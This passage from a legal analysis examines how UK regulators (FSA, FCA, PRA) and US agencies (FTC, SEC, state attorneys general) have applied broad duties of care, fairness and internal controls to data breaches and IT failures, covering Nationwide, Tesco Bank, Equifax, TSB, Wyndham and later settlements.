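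According to the FSA, Nationwide should have identified where its customer information was at risk and managed those risks. It could have made it harder to copy data to portable devices, checked that the devices held only what staff needed, and trained staff for their particular jobs. It also needed a procedure for finding out what a lost device contained. Nationwide's security policies were scattered across an internal website with no search function, and it asked staff to certify that they had read them. A decade later, RI Advice relied on similar confirmation from its advisers.

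The FSA had published a report in November 2004 that warned firms against relying on annual sign-offs and drew attention to portable storage. Nationwide had analysed the report that year, and its own staff had recommended improvements. These facts are a good answer to the charge of hindsight. But the FSA both wrote the guidance and decided whether Nationwide had met the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, the evidence of good practice came from tug masters who had no part in the lawsuit.

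Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B UK E-news, Issue 54* reported that the Nationwide fine was the FSA's first for data security failings. When the FSA later fined the insurer Norwich Union Life £1.26 million for exposing customers to fraud, it listed three other fines in the previous two years for information security lapses and fraud, including Nationwide's.

Tesco Bank had an even clearer warning. Over 48 hours in November 2016, attackers used an algorithm to generate genuine Tesco Bank debit card numbers and took £2.26 million through unauthorised transactions. The attack affected 8,261 of the bank's 131,000 current accounts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA fine Tesco Bank £16.4 million for failures in 2016 cyber-attack* (2018). Financial Institutions News' *FCA fines Tesco Bank for failing to prevent cyber attack* (2018) notes that the attackers stole no personal data, so a rule limited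 to protecting personal data would not have covered the attack.

The FCA applied Principle 2, which broadly requires skill, care and diligence, and found that Tesco Bank had fallen short in designing and distributing its debit card, setting up its authentication and fraud detection rules, and responding to the attack. The bank had also received a very specific warning about this type of attack but did not properly address it until the attack had started. Mark Steward, the FCA's head of enforcement, said the regulator had "no tolerance for banks that fail to protect customers from foreseeable risks". The warning made the risk foreseeable, so fault was much easier to show.

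The FCA reduced the penalty twice. It gave Tesco Bank 30% credit for cooperating, compensating customers in full and stopping many of the fraudulent transactions, and then took off another 30% for early settlement:

£33,562,400 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ £16.4 million

Even after both reductions, the fine was about seven times what the attackers took. The FCA also used the announcement to tell other banks that their boards should decide how much cyber crime risk to accept, make sure the bank rehearses its response plans, and investigate the root cause of any attack.

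### Equifax Ltd and its parent company

Equifax Ltd, a British credit reference agency, sent consumers' data to its American parent, Equifax Inc, for processing on servers in Georgia. On 8 March 2017 a US government body published an alert about a flaw in software that Equifax Inc used. Two days later, intruders were scanning the company's systems for that flaw. They reached the records of up to 13,764,291 people in Britain before Equifax Inc detected them on 29 July. Equifax Ltd learned of the intrusion on 7 September, about five minutes before its parent told the public.

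The FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how Equifax Ltd, the British company, failed to supervise its parent, Equifax Inc. Equifax Ltd had never treated sending data to its parent as outsourcing, so it did not make the checks it would have made on an outside supplier. It did not use its contractual right to audit Equifax Inc. It knew that its parent was slow to install security updates, yet it relied on the parent's certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It also kept no record of the data it had sent, because it wrongly believed that Equifax Inc had deleted the data. The FCA expected Equifax Ltd to identify the risks of sending data to its parent, check the parent's security and act on the known weaknesses.

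A detailed rule in the FCA's handbook supported this reading of Principle 3 by making firms fully responsible for their obligations when they outsource important functions. The guidance on Principle 3 itself is a little more lenient. Under the FCA's *Principles for Businesses* (2025), a group member's poor risk management does not automatically put the regulated firm in breach, but its potential impact counts in judging whether the firm's own systems are adequate. The unused audit right and the known delays with updates therefore matter because they were faults of Equifax Ltd, not only of its parent.

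The FCA applied Principles 6 and 7 to Equifax Ltd's conduct after the hack. The company decided not to notify 512,416 people whose names, birth dates and phone numbers the hackers had accessed, because it considered finding their addresses too "resource intensive". It suspended most quality checks on its complaint handling. It also announced that it would contact 400,000 people, although it knew that the hack had potentially affected 15.1 million.

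Britain's data protection regulator had already fined Equifax Ltd £500,000 in 2018 over the same hack, as the FCA's *Financial watchdog fines Equifax Ltd £11 million* records. The FCA's fine, for breaching three general duties, was 22 times as large. Britain has since added more specific requirements on operational resilience, according to the Solicitors Journal's *The details of the fine imposed on Equifax Ltd*. The Principles already covered the problem before those requirements existed.

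### TSB and failures with no attacker

TSB ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, until 2018. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of its own platform, which Sabadell's IT business, SABIS, would build and operate. TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use their accounts. On the Monday, only about 10% of internet banking logins succeeded, and 59% of internet payments failed. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32,705,762 in redress.

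Nobody had attacked TSB. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) attributes the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding, but the FCA did not treat a coding error as a breach in itself. It fined TSB for the decisions that had let those errors reach customers:

- TSB set a target date and planned backwards from it. In September 2017 it decided that the programme needed a new plan, and nine days later, before finishing that plan, it publicly announced a new target of early 2018.
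- It cut back a test of its online services in a setup where its data centres ran in parallel. TSB considered the risk that the test would disrupt services already running, but not the risk of leaving it out. The FCA thought the test would probably have found a fault that later shut customers out.
- It never made a full formal assessment at the start of whether SABIS could build and run the platform, although SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers.
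- It could not return to the old platform after the move, yet its incident manuals covered only the first 48 hours of a crisis.

The FCA treated the poor supervision of SABIS and the missing test as breaches of Principle 2, and the poor planning, governance and crisis preparation as breaches of Principle 3. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, fined TSB another £18.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) relies on its Fundamental Rules 2 and 6, which resemble the FCA's Principles 2 and 3. The two fines came to £48.65 million and would have been £69.5 million without the discounts, according to the Bank of England.

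TSB had one argument that a tribunal might have taken seriously. The bank said it would not have gone ahead had it thought an incident on this scale might occur, and the FCA accepts that failing to prevent an unforeseeable risk does not breach Principle 3. The FCA answered that a bank making such a large, irreversible change should prepare for something worse than it expects. TSB might well have disputed the facts too, since it had rejected several key findings of an independent review it had commissioned. Because TSB settled, no tribunal ruled on either point.

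Before the TSB case, the FCA had fined RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank £42 million in November 2014 over an IT problem, according to *The UK FCA's first fine in respect of a cyber-attack*. British regulators later penalised Citigroup over a trading error. TSB's case is especially useful for thinking about AI agents because the harm came from the firm's own new system. A firm that launches an agent without adequate testing, relies on its supplier's assurances and has no way to switch back would be open to most of the same criticisms.

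### The fine on Carlos Abarca

Carlos Abarca, who had previously run SABIS's Spanish company, was TSB's chief information officer during the move. On 13 April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620. According to the law firm Linklaters, this was the first enforcement action against a senior manager for breaching the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. Rule 2, which does not mention computers or suppliers, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements.

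The case centred on a letter of 5 April 2018, in which SABIS told TSB it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and SABIS's most important suppliers had attached conditions to their own confirmations. Abarca assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, which he did not attach. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' statements critically. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes these assurances as partly statements of "good intention or expectation". The PRA expected him to get evidence of completed work, and to reassess SABIS after the problems with services that had moved to the platform early.

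The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside the "range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. This standard resembles Justice Rofe's test in the RI Advice case, since both compare the defendant with a competent person in the same field. The PRA made no finding that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, and acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the original launch. It set the penalty at 15% of his annual income of £777,356.86, or £116,600, and then applied the 30% settlement discount.

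The PRA used its Outsourcing Rules, which are more specific about how banks must supervise suppliers, to interpret the general duty. The wording of Rule 2 would also cover a manager whose firm had broken only a broad principle, but Abarca's case did not require a decision on that. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the PRA criticised Abarca's own conduct, which leaves open whether senior managers can be liable for failings by the people under them. The firm expected more fines because the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

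### The banks' challenge to the Principles

Payment protection insurance covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, they become unable to work. British banks sold it to many people for whom it was unsuitable. In August 2010 the FSA published a policy on handling the resulting complaints, under which customers could receive compensation for a seller's breach of the Principles. The British Bankers Association asked the High Court to declare the policy unlawful. Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011).

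The banks first argued that breaches of the Principles could not lead to compensation because customers cannot sue over them. The judge held that this restriction applies only to claims in court, according to the law firm RPC's *BBA abandons PPI judicial review*. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes outside court, can therefore consider the Principles when deciding whether to award a customer compensation.

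The banks also argued that the FSA's detailed rules on insurance sales already set out what the Principles required of sellers, so the FSA could not use the Principles to contradict those rules or add to them. They gave the example of refunds on policies that customers cancelled early. The detailed rules required sellers to put the refund terms in a written summary and tell customers that it was important to read it. The FSA now expected sellers to explain the terms aloud, or to point them out and give customers time to read them. The banks had trained their staff to follow the detailed rules and saw this as a new obligation.

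The FSA replied that detailed rules always leave gaps. No detailed rule, for example, prohibited selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim on it. If the detailed rules displaced the Principles, the FSA would need a rule for every sales method, including methods firms had invented to avoid existing rules. Black and colleagues had used the same reasoning in their example of the broker who bundles small orders.

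Ouseley agreed with the FSA. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that day that he described the Principles as the "ever present substrata" to which the specific rules are added. According to the Law Gazette's *Financial Services Authority*, firms must always comply with the Principles, and the specific rules are only applications of them. The Principles could therefore add to the detailed rules. The New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported that the banks decided not to appeal.

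The ruling firmly supports the technology fines on one point, that a firm cannot defend itself by showing that it followed every detailed rule or that no detailed rule covered the technology. The FSA had already assumed this when it fined Nationwide under Principle 3 alone. But Ouseley was deciding whether a policy on complaints was lawful, not whether any firm had broken a Principle, so he had no reason to consider what makes risk management systems "adequate" or how much testing a bank should do before it replaces its computer systems. The FSA had also told him that it would not enforce the Principles where they conflicted with a specific rule, so a firm would still have a defence if such a rule had required exactly what it did.

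A 2018 case comes closer to the reasoning in the technology fines. Berkeley Burke, a pension administrator, had accepted a customer's investment in a scheme that turned out to be a fraud. The Ombudsman found that the firm should have investigated the scheme first, relying partly on Principle 2, according to Mondaq. Berkeley Burke argued that the Ombudsman had wrongly created a specific duty to investigate from general principles, an issue set out in ICLR's *Regina (Berkeley Burke SIPP Administration Ltd) v Financial Ombudsman Service Limited* (2018). The High Court rejected its challenge.

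Regulators take the same step when they derive a duty to check a supplier's work from "due skill, care and diligence". The Ombudsman, however, decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, whereas the FCA must prove fault before it can fine a firm. Nationwide, Tesco Bank, Equifax Ltd and TSB could each have made the FCA or its predecessor prove fault before the tribunal, but each settled in return for a reduced fine.

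## How did a US ban on unfair practices come to cover data security?

None of the main British technology fines reached a judge, but in the United States the hotel company Wyndham fought its case in court. It argued that the ban on unfair practices in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act gave the FTC no power over its cybersecurity. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

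### The test for unfairness

The 1914 Act at first banned only unfair methods of competition. Courts read this as protecting competitors and not consumers, so in 1938 Congress added a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 1964 the FTC listed three considerations for deciding what was unfair: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices in a controversial attempt to regulate advertising to children, and Congress asked it to explain the limits of that power.

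The FTC said in its 1980 policy statement that unjustified consumer injury was its main concern and could be enough by itself to make a practice unfair. It also stopped treating immorality as a separate ground. Congress followed this approach in 1994 when it wrote three conditions into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n): the injury must be substantial, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits must not outweigh it. Public policy can count as evidence, but it cannot be the main basis for the decision.

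Weak data security can meet these conditions. Under the 1980 statement, trivial and speculative harms do not count, but a small harm to many people can be substantial, as in many thefts of card details. Hotel guests cannot inspect the hotel's servers before they hand over a card. The main benefit of weak security is the money the firm saves, some of which may reach customers as lower prices, so the third condition usually depends on whether better security would have cost more than it was worth.

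### From broken promises to weak security

The FTC has applied section 5 to privacy and data security since the mid-1990s, and it can bring a case on grounds of either deception or unfairness, as the privacy scholar Solove (2015) explains. The early cases concerned broken promises. In 2002 the FTC settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality to people who signed up for email reminders to take the antidepressant Prozac. An employee had sent a message that showed all 669 subscribers one another's addresses. In a deception case the FTC has to show that the company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, but it does not have to meet the three conditions for unfairness.

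A company that promises nothing about security is hard to accuse of deception. In 2005 the FTC brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores, after criminals made fraudulent purchases with copies of customers' bank cards. It accused the chain of an unfair practice, failing to take reasonable security measures, rather than deception. BJ's settled, as did most of the companies that the FTC accused of weak security over the next decade, so no appeals court tested the FTC's reading of "unfair" until Wyndham challenged it.

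### Three intrusions at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details in a property management system, which Wyndham managed and connected to its own network. Like RI Advice, Wyndham faced a claim over computers in businesses it did not own.

In April 2008 hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's local network and guessed login details until they reached an administrator account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers again entered through an administrator account and took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, when customers complained about fraudulent charges. It then found the malicious software from the first attack on the systems of more than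 30 hotels. A third intrusion in late 2009 exposed about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels, and Wyndham learned of it only when a card company received complaints. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 consumers affected and at least $10.6 million in fraud.

The FTC's complaint described basic failures. Hotels stored card details in readable text. One hotel's system, made by Micros Systems, had "micros" as both its user ID and its password. Wyndham had not put firewalls between the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet, and it let at least one hotel connect to its network using an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. Meanwhile, Wyndham told customers in its privacy policy that it followed "industry standard practices" and used encryption and firewalls.

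The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012, alleging both deception and unfairness. The trial court refused to dismiss the case but allowed Wyndham to appeal two questions of law before any trial: whether the ban on unfair practices gives the FTC power over cybersecurity, and whether Wyndham had fair notice that its own practices could break the law. In this kind of appeal, judges assume that the regulator's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the listed failures occurred.

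### Can a victim of crime treat its customers unfairly?

Wyndham argued that the ordinary meaning of "unfair" requires more than the three statutory conditions. Judge Ambro, writing for a unanimous panel, accepted that the conditions might not be a complete list, but he found each extra requirement Wyndham proposed either unpersuasive or satisfied by the FTC's allegations.

Wyndham argued that only unscrupulous or unethical conduct is unfair, a reading the Supreme Court had rejected in 1972. Wyndham also cited a dictionary definition of "unfair" as not equitable. Judge Ambro replied that a company does not act equitably when it attracts customers with a privacy policy, spends too little on security to honour it, exposes those customers to losses and keeps the profits.

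A more natural objection was that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The Third Circuit found no legal authority for this view. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so a practice can be unfair before any crime happens. The law also generally holds people responsible for foreseeable harm, even when a criminal causes it directly. Wyndham did not claim that the intrusions were unforeseeable, and the court thought such a claim would be especially implausible for the second and third attacks. Foreseeability matters here much as it does under Britain's Principle 3.

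Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that were "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". Judge Ambro answered that a supermarket whose banana peels made 619,000 customers fall should hardly be immune. He did not explain why hotel locks would fall outside the FTC's power, and perhaps they do not. The three conditions could apply to a hotel chain's defective locks that led to thousands of thefts as easily as to its servers.

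The court did rely on Wyndham's privacy policy in one part of its unfairness analysis. The FTC had argued that guests could not reasonably avoid the harm because the policy had misled them about the company's security, and the court found this plausible. In a footnote, it left open whether consumers could avoid the harm if a company had made no promises. The FTC would have a good argument that they could not, since few customers can judge a company's security whether or not it publishes a policy.

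### Why later data security laws did not narrow the old one

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress passed three laws requiring the FTC to write data rules for children's websites, financial institutions and the disposal of consumer records. Wyndham argued that these laws would have been pointless if the FTC could already police data security under section 5, and that Congress must therefore have understood section 5 to exclude it.

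The company relied on a 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate tobacco. The Third Circuit found the argument against agency authority much stronger in the tobacco case. The FDA had said for decades that it lacked this authority, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws in the meantime. If the FDA had gained the authority, it would have had to ban products that Congress had chosen to leave on the market.

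Wyndham could not point to any such conflict between section 5 and the three data laws. The laws also went beyond section 5 by requiring the FTC to write rules, whereas section 5 only allowed it to act. The law on financial institutions relaxed the conditions for proving injury, and the law on children's websites let the FTC use a simpler procedure for making rules.

Wyndham also pointed out that in 1998 and 2000 the FTC had told Congress that it could not require companies to adopt "fair information practice policies". The court replied that those policies covered far more than security. The policies would have made companies tell consumers what data they collected and give them a say in its use, even where nobody had been injured.

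Four years earlier, Mr Justice Ouseley had similarly held in Britain that detailed rules on insurance sales did not displace the FSA's Principles. Neither court treated the existence of specific rules as evidence that the general duty did not apply in the same area.

### Fair notice

The US Constitution forbids punishment under a law that does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures section 5 required. Whether this argument succeeded depended on how much notice Wyndham was entitled to, which its legal tactics helped to decide.

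Courts require the most notice when they defer to a regulator's interpretation of the law. The regulator may choose any reasonable reading, including a stricter one than a judge would choose, and may change it under a new president. A company must therefore be able to identify the regulator's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". When judges interpret a statute themselves, companies need less warning because they can predict the result using the same methods as judges. For a civil law on economic activity, a company lacks fair notice only if the standard is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

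Wyndham demanded notice with ascertainable certainty. But by the Third Circuit's count, it had also told the courts seven times that the FTC had issued no interpretation of section 5 on cybersecurity that deserved deference. The court accepted that position, which meant that judges had to interpret the statute themselves and the lower standard of notice applied. Wyndham was entitled to notice only of what the statute meant, and it had that notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might apply the statute to its conduct.

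Later companies will probably face the lower standard whatever they argue, because judges now normally decide for themselves what a law like section 5 means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to regulators' readings of ambiguous statutes.

The Third Circuit then asked what Wyndham could have foreseen. It read the three conditions as a cost-benefit test, which weighs the likelihood and expected size of the harm that consumers cannot avoid at a given level of security against the costs they would bear if the company spent more on security. Learned Hand had put the same idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*. Under that formula, a precaution is required if its burden is less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size.

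Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that firewalls costing $200,000 would have cut the chance of a loss like Wyndham's from 30% to 10%:

(30% − 10%) × $10.6 million = $2.12 million

The expected saving is more than ten times the cost, so leaving out the firewalls would fail the test. In practice, nobody knows such probabilities precisely. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said that due process does not entitle a company to a rule that prevents them all.

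On the facts alleged, Wyndham's conduct was not borderline. The FTC accused the company of having no firewall at critical points and leaving certain customer files entirely unencrypted, not merely of using weak firewalls or encryption. The court added that by the second attack at the latest, it should have been "painfully clear" that a judge could find the company's security inadequate.

The court also said that an FTC guidebook and earlier FTC complaints could have warned Wyndham. The guidebook, published for businesses in 2007, recommended firewalls, strong passwords, software updates and a plan for responding to breaches. It advised against many of the practices in the FTC's complaint, though without stating that section 5 required any of the recommended measures. The FTC had also issued four or five complaints against other companies before the first attack on Wyndham. The court compared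 the Wyndham complaint with one of these, the 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment card processor, and all five groups of allegations matched closely. In both, the FTC alleged that the company stored card data in a vulnerable form, neglected known methods of attack, allowed weak passwords, failed to limit connections between computers and the internet, and failed to detect intruders.

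In a footnote, the judges conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. At the hearing, they had asked the FTC whether it had ever told the public to consult the complaints, and it could not give an example. But Wyndham argued only that the complaints did not show what the law required, not that it was unaware of them.

The FTC called the Wyndham opinion a "must read for business executives and attorneys" (Gibson Dunn, 2015). The ruling is strong authority that weak cybersecurity can be an unfair practice, because Wyndham contested the point with experienced lawyers and lost. Its reasoning on notice is a less reliable guide to other cases, because it depended partly on Wyndham's concessions and on unusually bad alleged facts. A company with ordinary defences and only one breach could argue lack of notice more persuasively.

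Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had failed the three-part test. It agreed to maintain a security programme for 20 years and paid no money. The medical laboratory LabMD and the device maker D-Link later resisted the FTC more successfully.

### Do settlements tell other firms what the law requires?

*"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) counts 47 cases that the FTC had brought over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices, most of which companies settled. Scholars disagree about whether settlements can give other companies fair notice.

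Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the settlements work in practice like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. Lawyers who advise companies study each new complaint and order much as they would a court decision. The FTC builds on its earlier cases, so its demands develop gradually and follow a pattern. Solove and Hartzog also describe how the FTC shifted from enforcing companies' own promises towards general standards that apply whatever a company has promised.

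Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick had already taken the opposite view in *Psychics, Russian Roulette, and Data Security* (2013). A consent order binds only the company that accepts it and does not explain which of that company's failures made its security unreasonable. They argued that other companies therefore have to guess at a standard the FTC keeps hidden. Justin Hurwitz, in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), rejects the comparison with common law. Judges make common law by deciding disputes between opposing parties, and their decisions bind later courts. When a company settles with the FTC, no independent judge tests the FTC's theory of the case.

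Wyndham made a version of the critics' argument, and the Third Circuit partly agreed. It accepted that the consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what section 5 specifically requires, because the companies that sign them admit no liability and each order sets out only what one company must do in future. The complaints were more useful because the commissioners had voted to issue them and because they showed which practices the FTC thought unlawful. A complaint can therefore warn other companies of possible liability even though it does not bind them.

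A complaint usually lists several failures and alleges that they were unreasonable "taken together". A company with only two of those failures therefore cannot tell whether it has done enough, though a company with all of them can tell it is at risk. Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about how lawyers use settlements, but the critics are right that settlements give little guidance on the minimum security required. Fair notice, as the Third Circuit defined it, requires only that companies be able to foresee that a court could rule against them, not that they know the minimum.

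A settlement can be an unreliable guide to the law because the FTC can later set it aside. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its final consent order against Rytr, which had banned the company from offering AI-generated customer reviews. According to Mondaq, the FTC reviewed the order in response to President Trump's AI policy and decided that the facts in its original complaint did not support a violation of section 5. It also said that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Any company that had treated the complaint as a statement of the law would have had to reconsider, even though no court had ruled on it.

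### What the FTC can order after a first breach

The FTC cannot fine a company simply for breaking section 5 for the first time. Its main power is to order the company to change its conduct, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The text of section 5 on govinfo sets the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation. In December 2025, the FTC gave the inflation-adjusted maximum as $51,744.

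Section 13(b) of the Act allows the FTC to ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for decades courts also used it to order companies to repay consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. It held that the power to grant an injunction does not include the power to order repayment. The FTC sued Wyndham under section 13(b), so in a similar lawsuit today it could ask the court to order better security but could not use that section to recover the $10.6 million.

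| Situation | Money the FTC can seek |
|---|---|
| First breach of section 5, with no specific rule or earlier order broken | No penalty, and no refunds through an injunction |
| Breach of an FTC order that already binds the company | A penalty for each violation, with each day of a continuing failure counted separately |
| Knowing breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices | A penalty for each violation, and refunds through the courts |
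| Conduct covered by a final FTC order against the company, if a reasonable person would have known it was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds or damages for consumers, but no punitive damages |

Careless security is seldom dishonest or fraudulent, so the last route will rarely help victims of a data breach. Specific rules give the FTC more power, but it has to be willing to use them. In September 2026 the agency unanimously withdrew a policy statement that had required health and fitness apps to follow federal rules on notifying users of breaches, according to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (2026).

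ASIC obtained A$2.5 million from FIIG and the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million under equally broad rules, in both cases without an earlier order against the company. The FTC's vague standard is easier to defend because a company that misjudges it for the first time usually has to improve its security rather than pay a penalty. But this also gives companies less reason to spend money on security before anything goes wrong.

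### FTC cases since 2025

Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed to chair the FTC, has been wary of new interpretations of section 5. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's leaders prefer more established theories but that the agency remains active on data security. The theory that unreasonable security is an unfair practice, which Wyndham disputed ten years earlier, now counts as established.

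In January 2025 the FTC accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of failing to use multi-factor authentication or monitor for threats while advertising "award-winning security". The FTC later finalised a settlement. In December 2025 it announced two more settlements, both over alleged weak security and broken promises.

The FTC reached one settlement with Illuminate Education, which stores student records for schools. According to the complaint, a hacker reached the data of 10.1 million students in December 2021 by using the login details of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. An outside supplier had warned Illuminate about weaknesses in its network in January 2020. The company kept student data in plain text until at least January 2022, and waited nearly two years to tell some school districts about the breach. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the FTC also said Illuminate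 made the breach worse by poorly controlling how long it kept data. The order, which the FTC finalised in June 2026 after public comments, requires Illuminate to have a security programme and delete unnecessary data.

The other was with Illusory Systems, which ran a service called Nomad for transferring digital assets. According to the FTC, Nomad introduced inadequately tested code with a serious flaw in June 2022. Hackers began to exploit the flaw just over a month later and took about $186 million. Users lost more than $100 million even after Nomad recovered some of the assets. The FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2025) lists alleged failures including inadequate tests of individual pieces of code, no process for handling outsiders' reports of flaws, and no written security plan. In the first count, the FTC accuses Nomad of failing to use "reasonable and appropriate software development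 practices".

This case extends the theory beyond protecting personal data. The thieves were able to take money because a company had released software without testing it properly, much as TSB had. The FTC had already used its unfairness power outside data security in 2023, when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

The proposed order requires Nomad to return the recovered assets it has not yet given back, and to have an outside assessor check its security every two years. A senior manager must certify compliance each year. The Illuminate order contains similar duties, and neither order imposes a penalty. Both last 10 years, while such orders used to last 20, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders* notes.

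### What the states add

American states have their own laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and many let the state attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. States have also passed specific laws on data. A company may therefore have to pay states even if it pays the FTC nothing.

A month before the FTC announced its proposed consent order with Illuminate Education, the company agreed to pay California, New York and Connecticut a total of $5.1 million over the same breach, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). New York received $1.7 million, or about a dollar for each affected student there, and Connecticut received $150,000, or about five dollars each. The states also set more detailed requirements than the FTC. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* (Marashlian,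 2025) contrasts the FTC's general requirement for a security programme with California's requirements to check login accounts quarterly and keep backup databases separate from live ones. It concludes that meaningful enforcement increasingly comes from the states.

Some of that enforcement rests on specific rules. Connecticut relied on its Student Data Privacy Law, which requires educational companies to meet or exceed industry security standards, and California used a law on pupils' information for the first time. These settlements are therefore weaker evidence of how far a general ban on unfair practices can reach than their size might suggest.

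The largest recent state settlement came in July 2026, when the genetic testing company 23andMe agreed to pay $18 million to 42 attorneys general (Maundrill, 2026, *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement*). Its 2023 breach compromised the data of 6.9 million customers, and the states' investigation found that the company had not limited repeated password attempts or adequately monitored its systems (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). Connecticut, Michigan and New Jersey agreed to a settlement of up to $10 million over a medical data breach that affected 13.3 million people (Law360, *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*). These companies also settled, so the states recovered money without a judge deciding how much security the law required.

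## What has happened when companies fought these cases?

Companies seldom fight a cybersecurity case to the end. The Australian licensees admitted breaches, and the firms in the main British technology cases settled, as did most of the companies the FTC accused. Even Wyndham fought only over questions of law and settled before trial. Defendants who held out have often won, including the directors of two companies whose shareholders sued them.

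These results probably make the regulators' position look weaker than it is. A company with a poor defence has good reason to settle, especially where settling early reduces the fine, so the cases that reach judges probably include a disproportionate share of doubtful claims. The judges also gave quite different reasons for their rulings, only some of which would help a firm that faces a duty like section 912A.

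| Case | Duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FTC v. D-Link (2017) | Ban on unfair practices | A judge dismissed the unfairness claim before trial |
| LabMD v. FTC (2018) | Ban on unfair practices | An appeals court cancelled the FTC's order |
| M.D. Anderson v. HHS (2021) | Rules on encrypting and disclosing health data | An appeals court cancelled a $4,348,000 penalty |
| Marriott shareholders (2021) | Directors' duty to oversee the company | A judge dismissed the claim before trial |
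| SolarWinds shareholders (2022) | Directors' duty to oversee the company | A judge dismissed the claim before trial |
| SEC v. SolarWinds (2024) | Duty to have internal accounting controls, and bans on fraud | A judge dismissed most of the claims before trial |

### Hacked computers and accounting controls

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American companies with publicly traded shares. It has no general duty like section 912A to enforce against them, so it tried to use section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act as one. Congress added that section in 1977 as part of a law against bribing foreign officials. It requires companies to have "internal accounting controls" that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, people get access to the company's assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC reasoned that this covers hacking, because a computer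 network is an asset and a hacker has no authorisation to access it.

R.R. Donnelley, a business communications company, settled SEC charges based on this theory in June 2024. In late 2021, its detection system produced alerts about malicious software for more than three weeks before the company began to respond actively. Attackers took 70 gigabytes of data, some of it belonging to 29 of the company's 22,000 clients. The SEC (2024) found that the company lacked "cybersecurity-related internal accounting controls" and had poor procedures for reporting cybersecurity information to the managers who decide what to disclose to investors. R.R. Donnelley agreed to pay $2,125,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

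Two SEC commissioners, Peirce and Uyeda (2024), objected in *Hey, look, there’s a hoof cleaner!* that their colleagues were treating the provision as a "Swiss Army Statute" for imposing whatever policies they thought prudent. They traced its wording to a 1973 auditing standard, in which accounting controls protect assets that a company exchanges in transactions, such as cash. A computer system may process those transactions, but the company does not exchange the system itself. They contrasted the case with frauds the SEC had described in 2018, in which fake emails tricked finance staff into wiring money abroad. Those frauds reached the companies' cash, whereas R.R. Donnelley's investigation found no evidence that the attackers had entered its financial systems.

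The compliance writer Matt Kelly argued in *Did the SEC Get it Right in RR Donnelley & Sons?* (2024) that the SEC's reading might be right, pointing to the words about access to assets. Taken alone, those words describe a break-in to a company's network, but they appear in a list of things that accounting controls must achieve.

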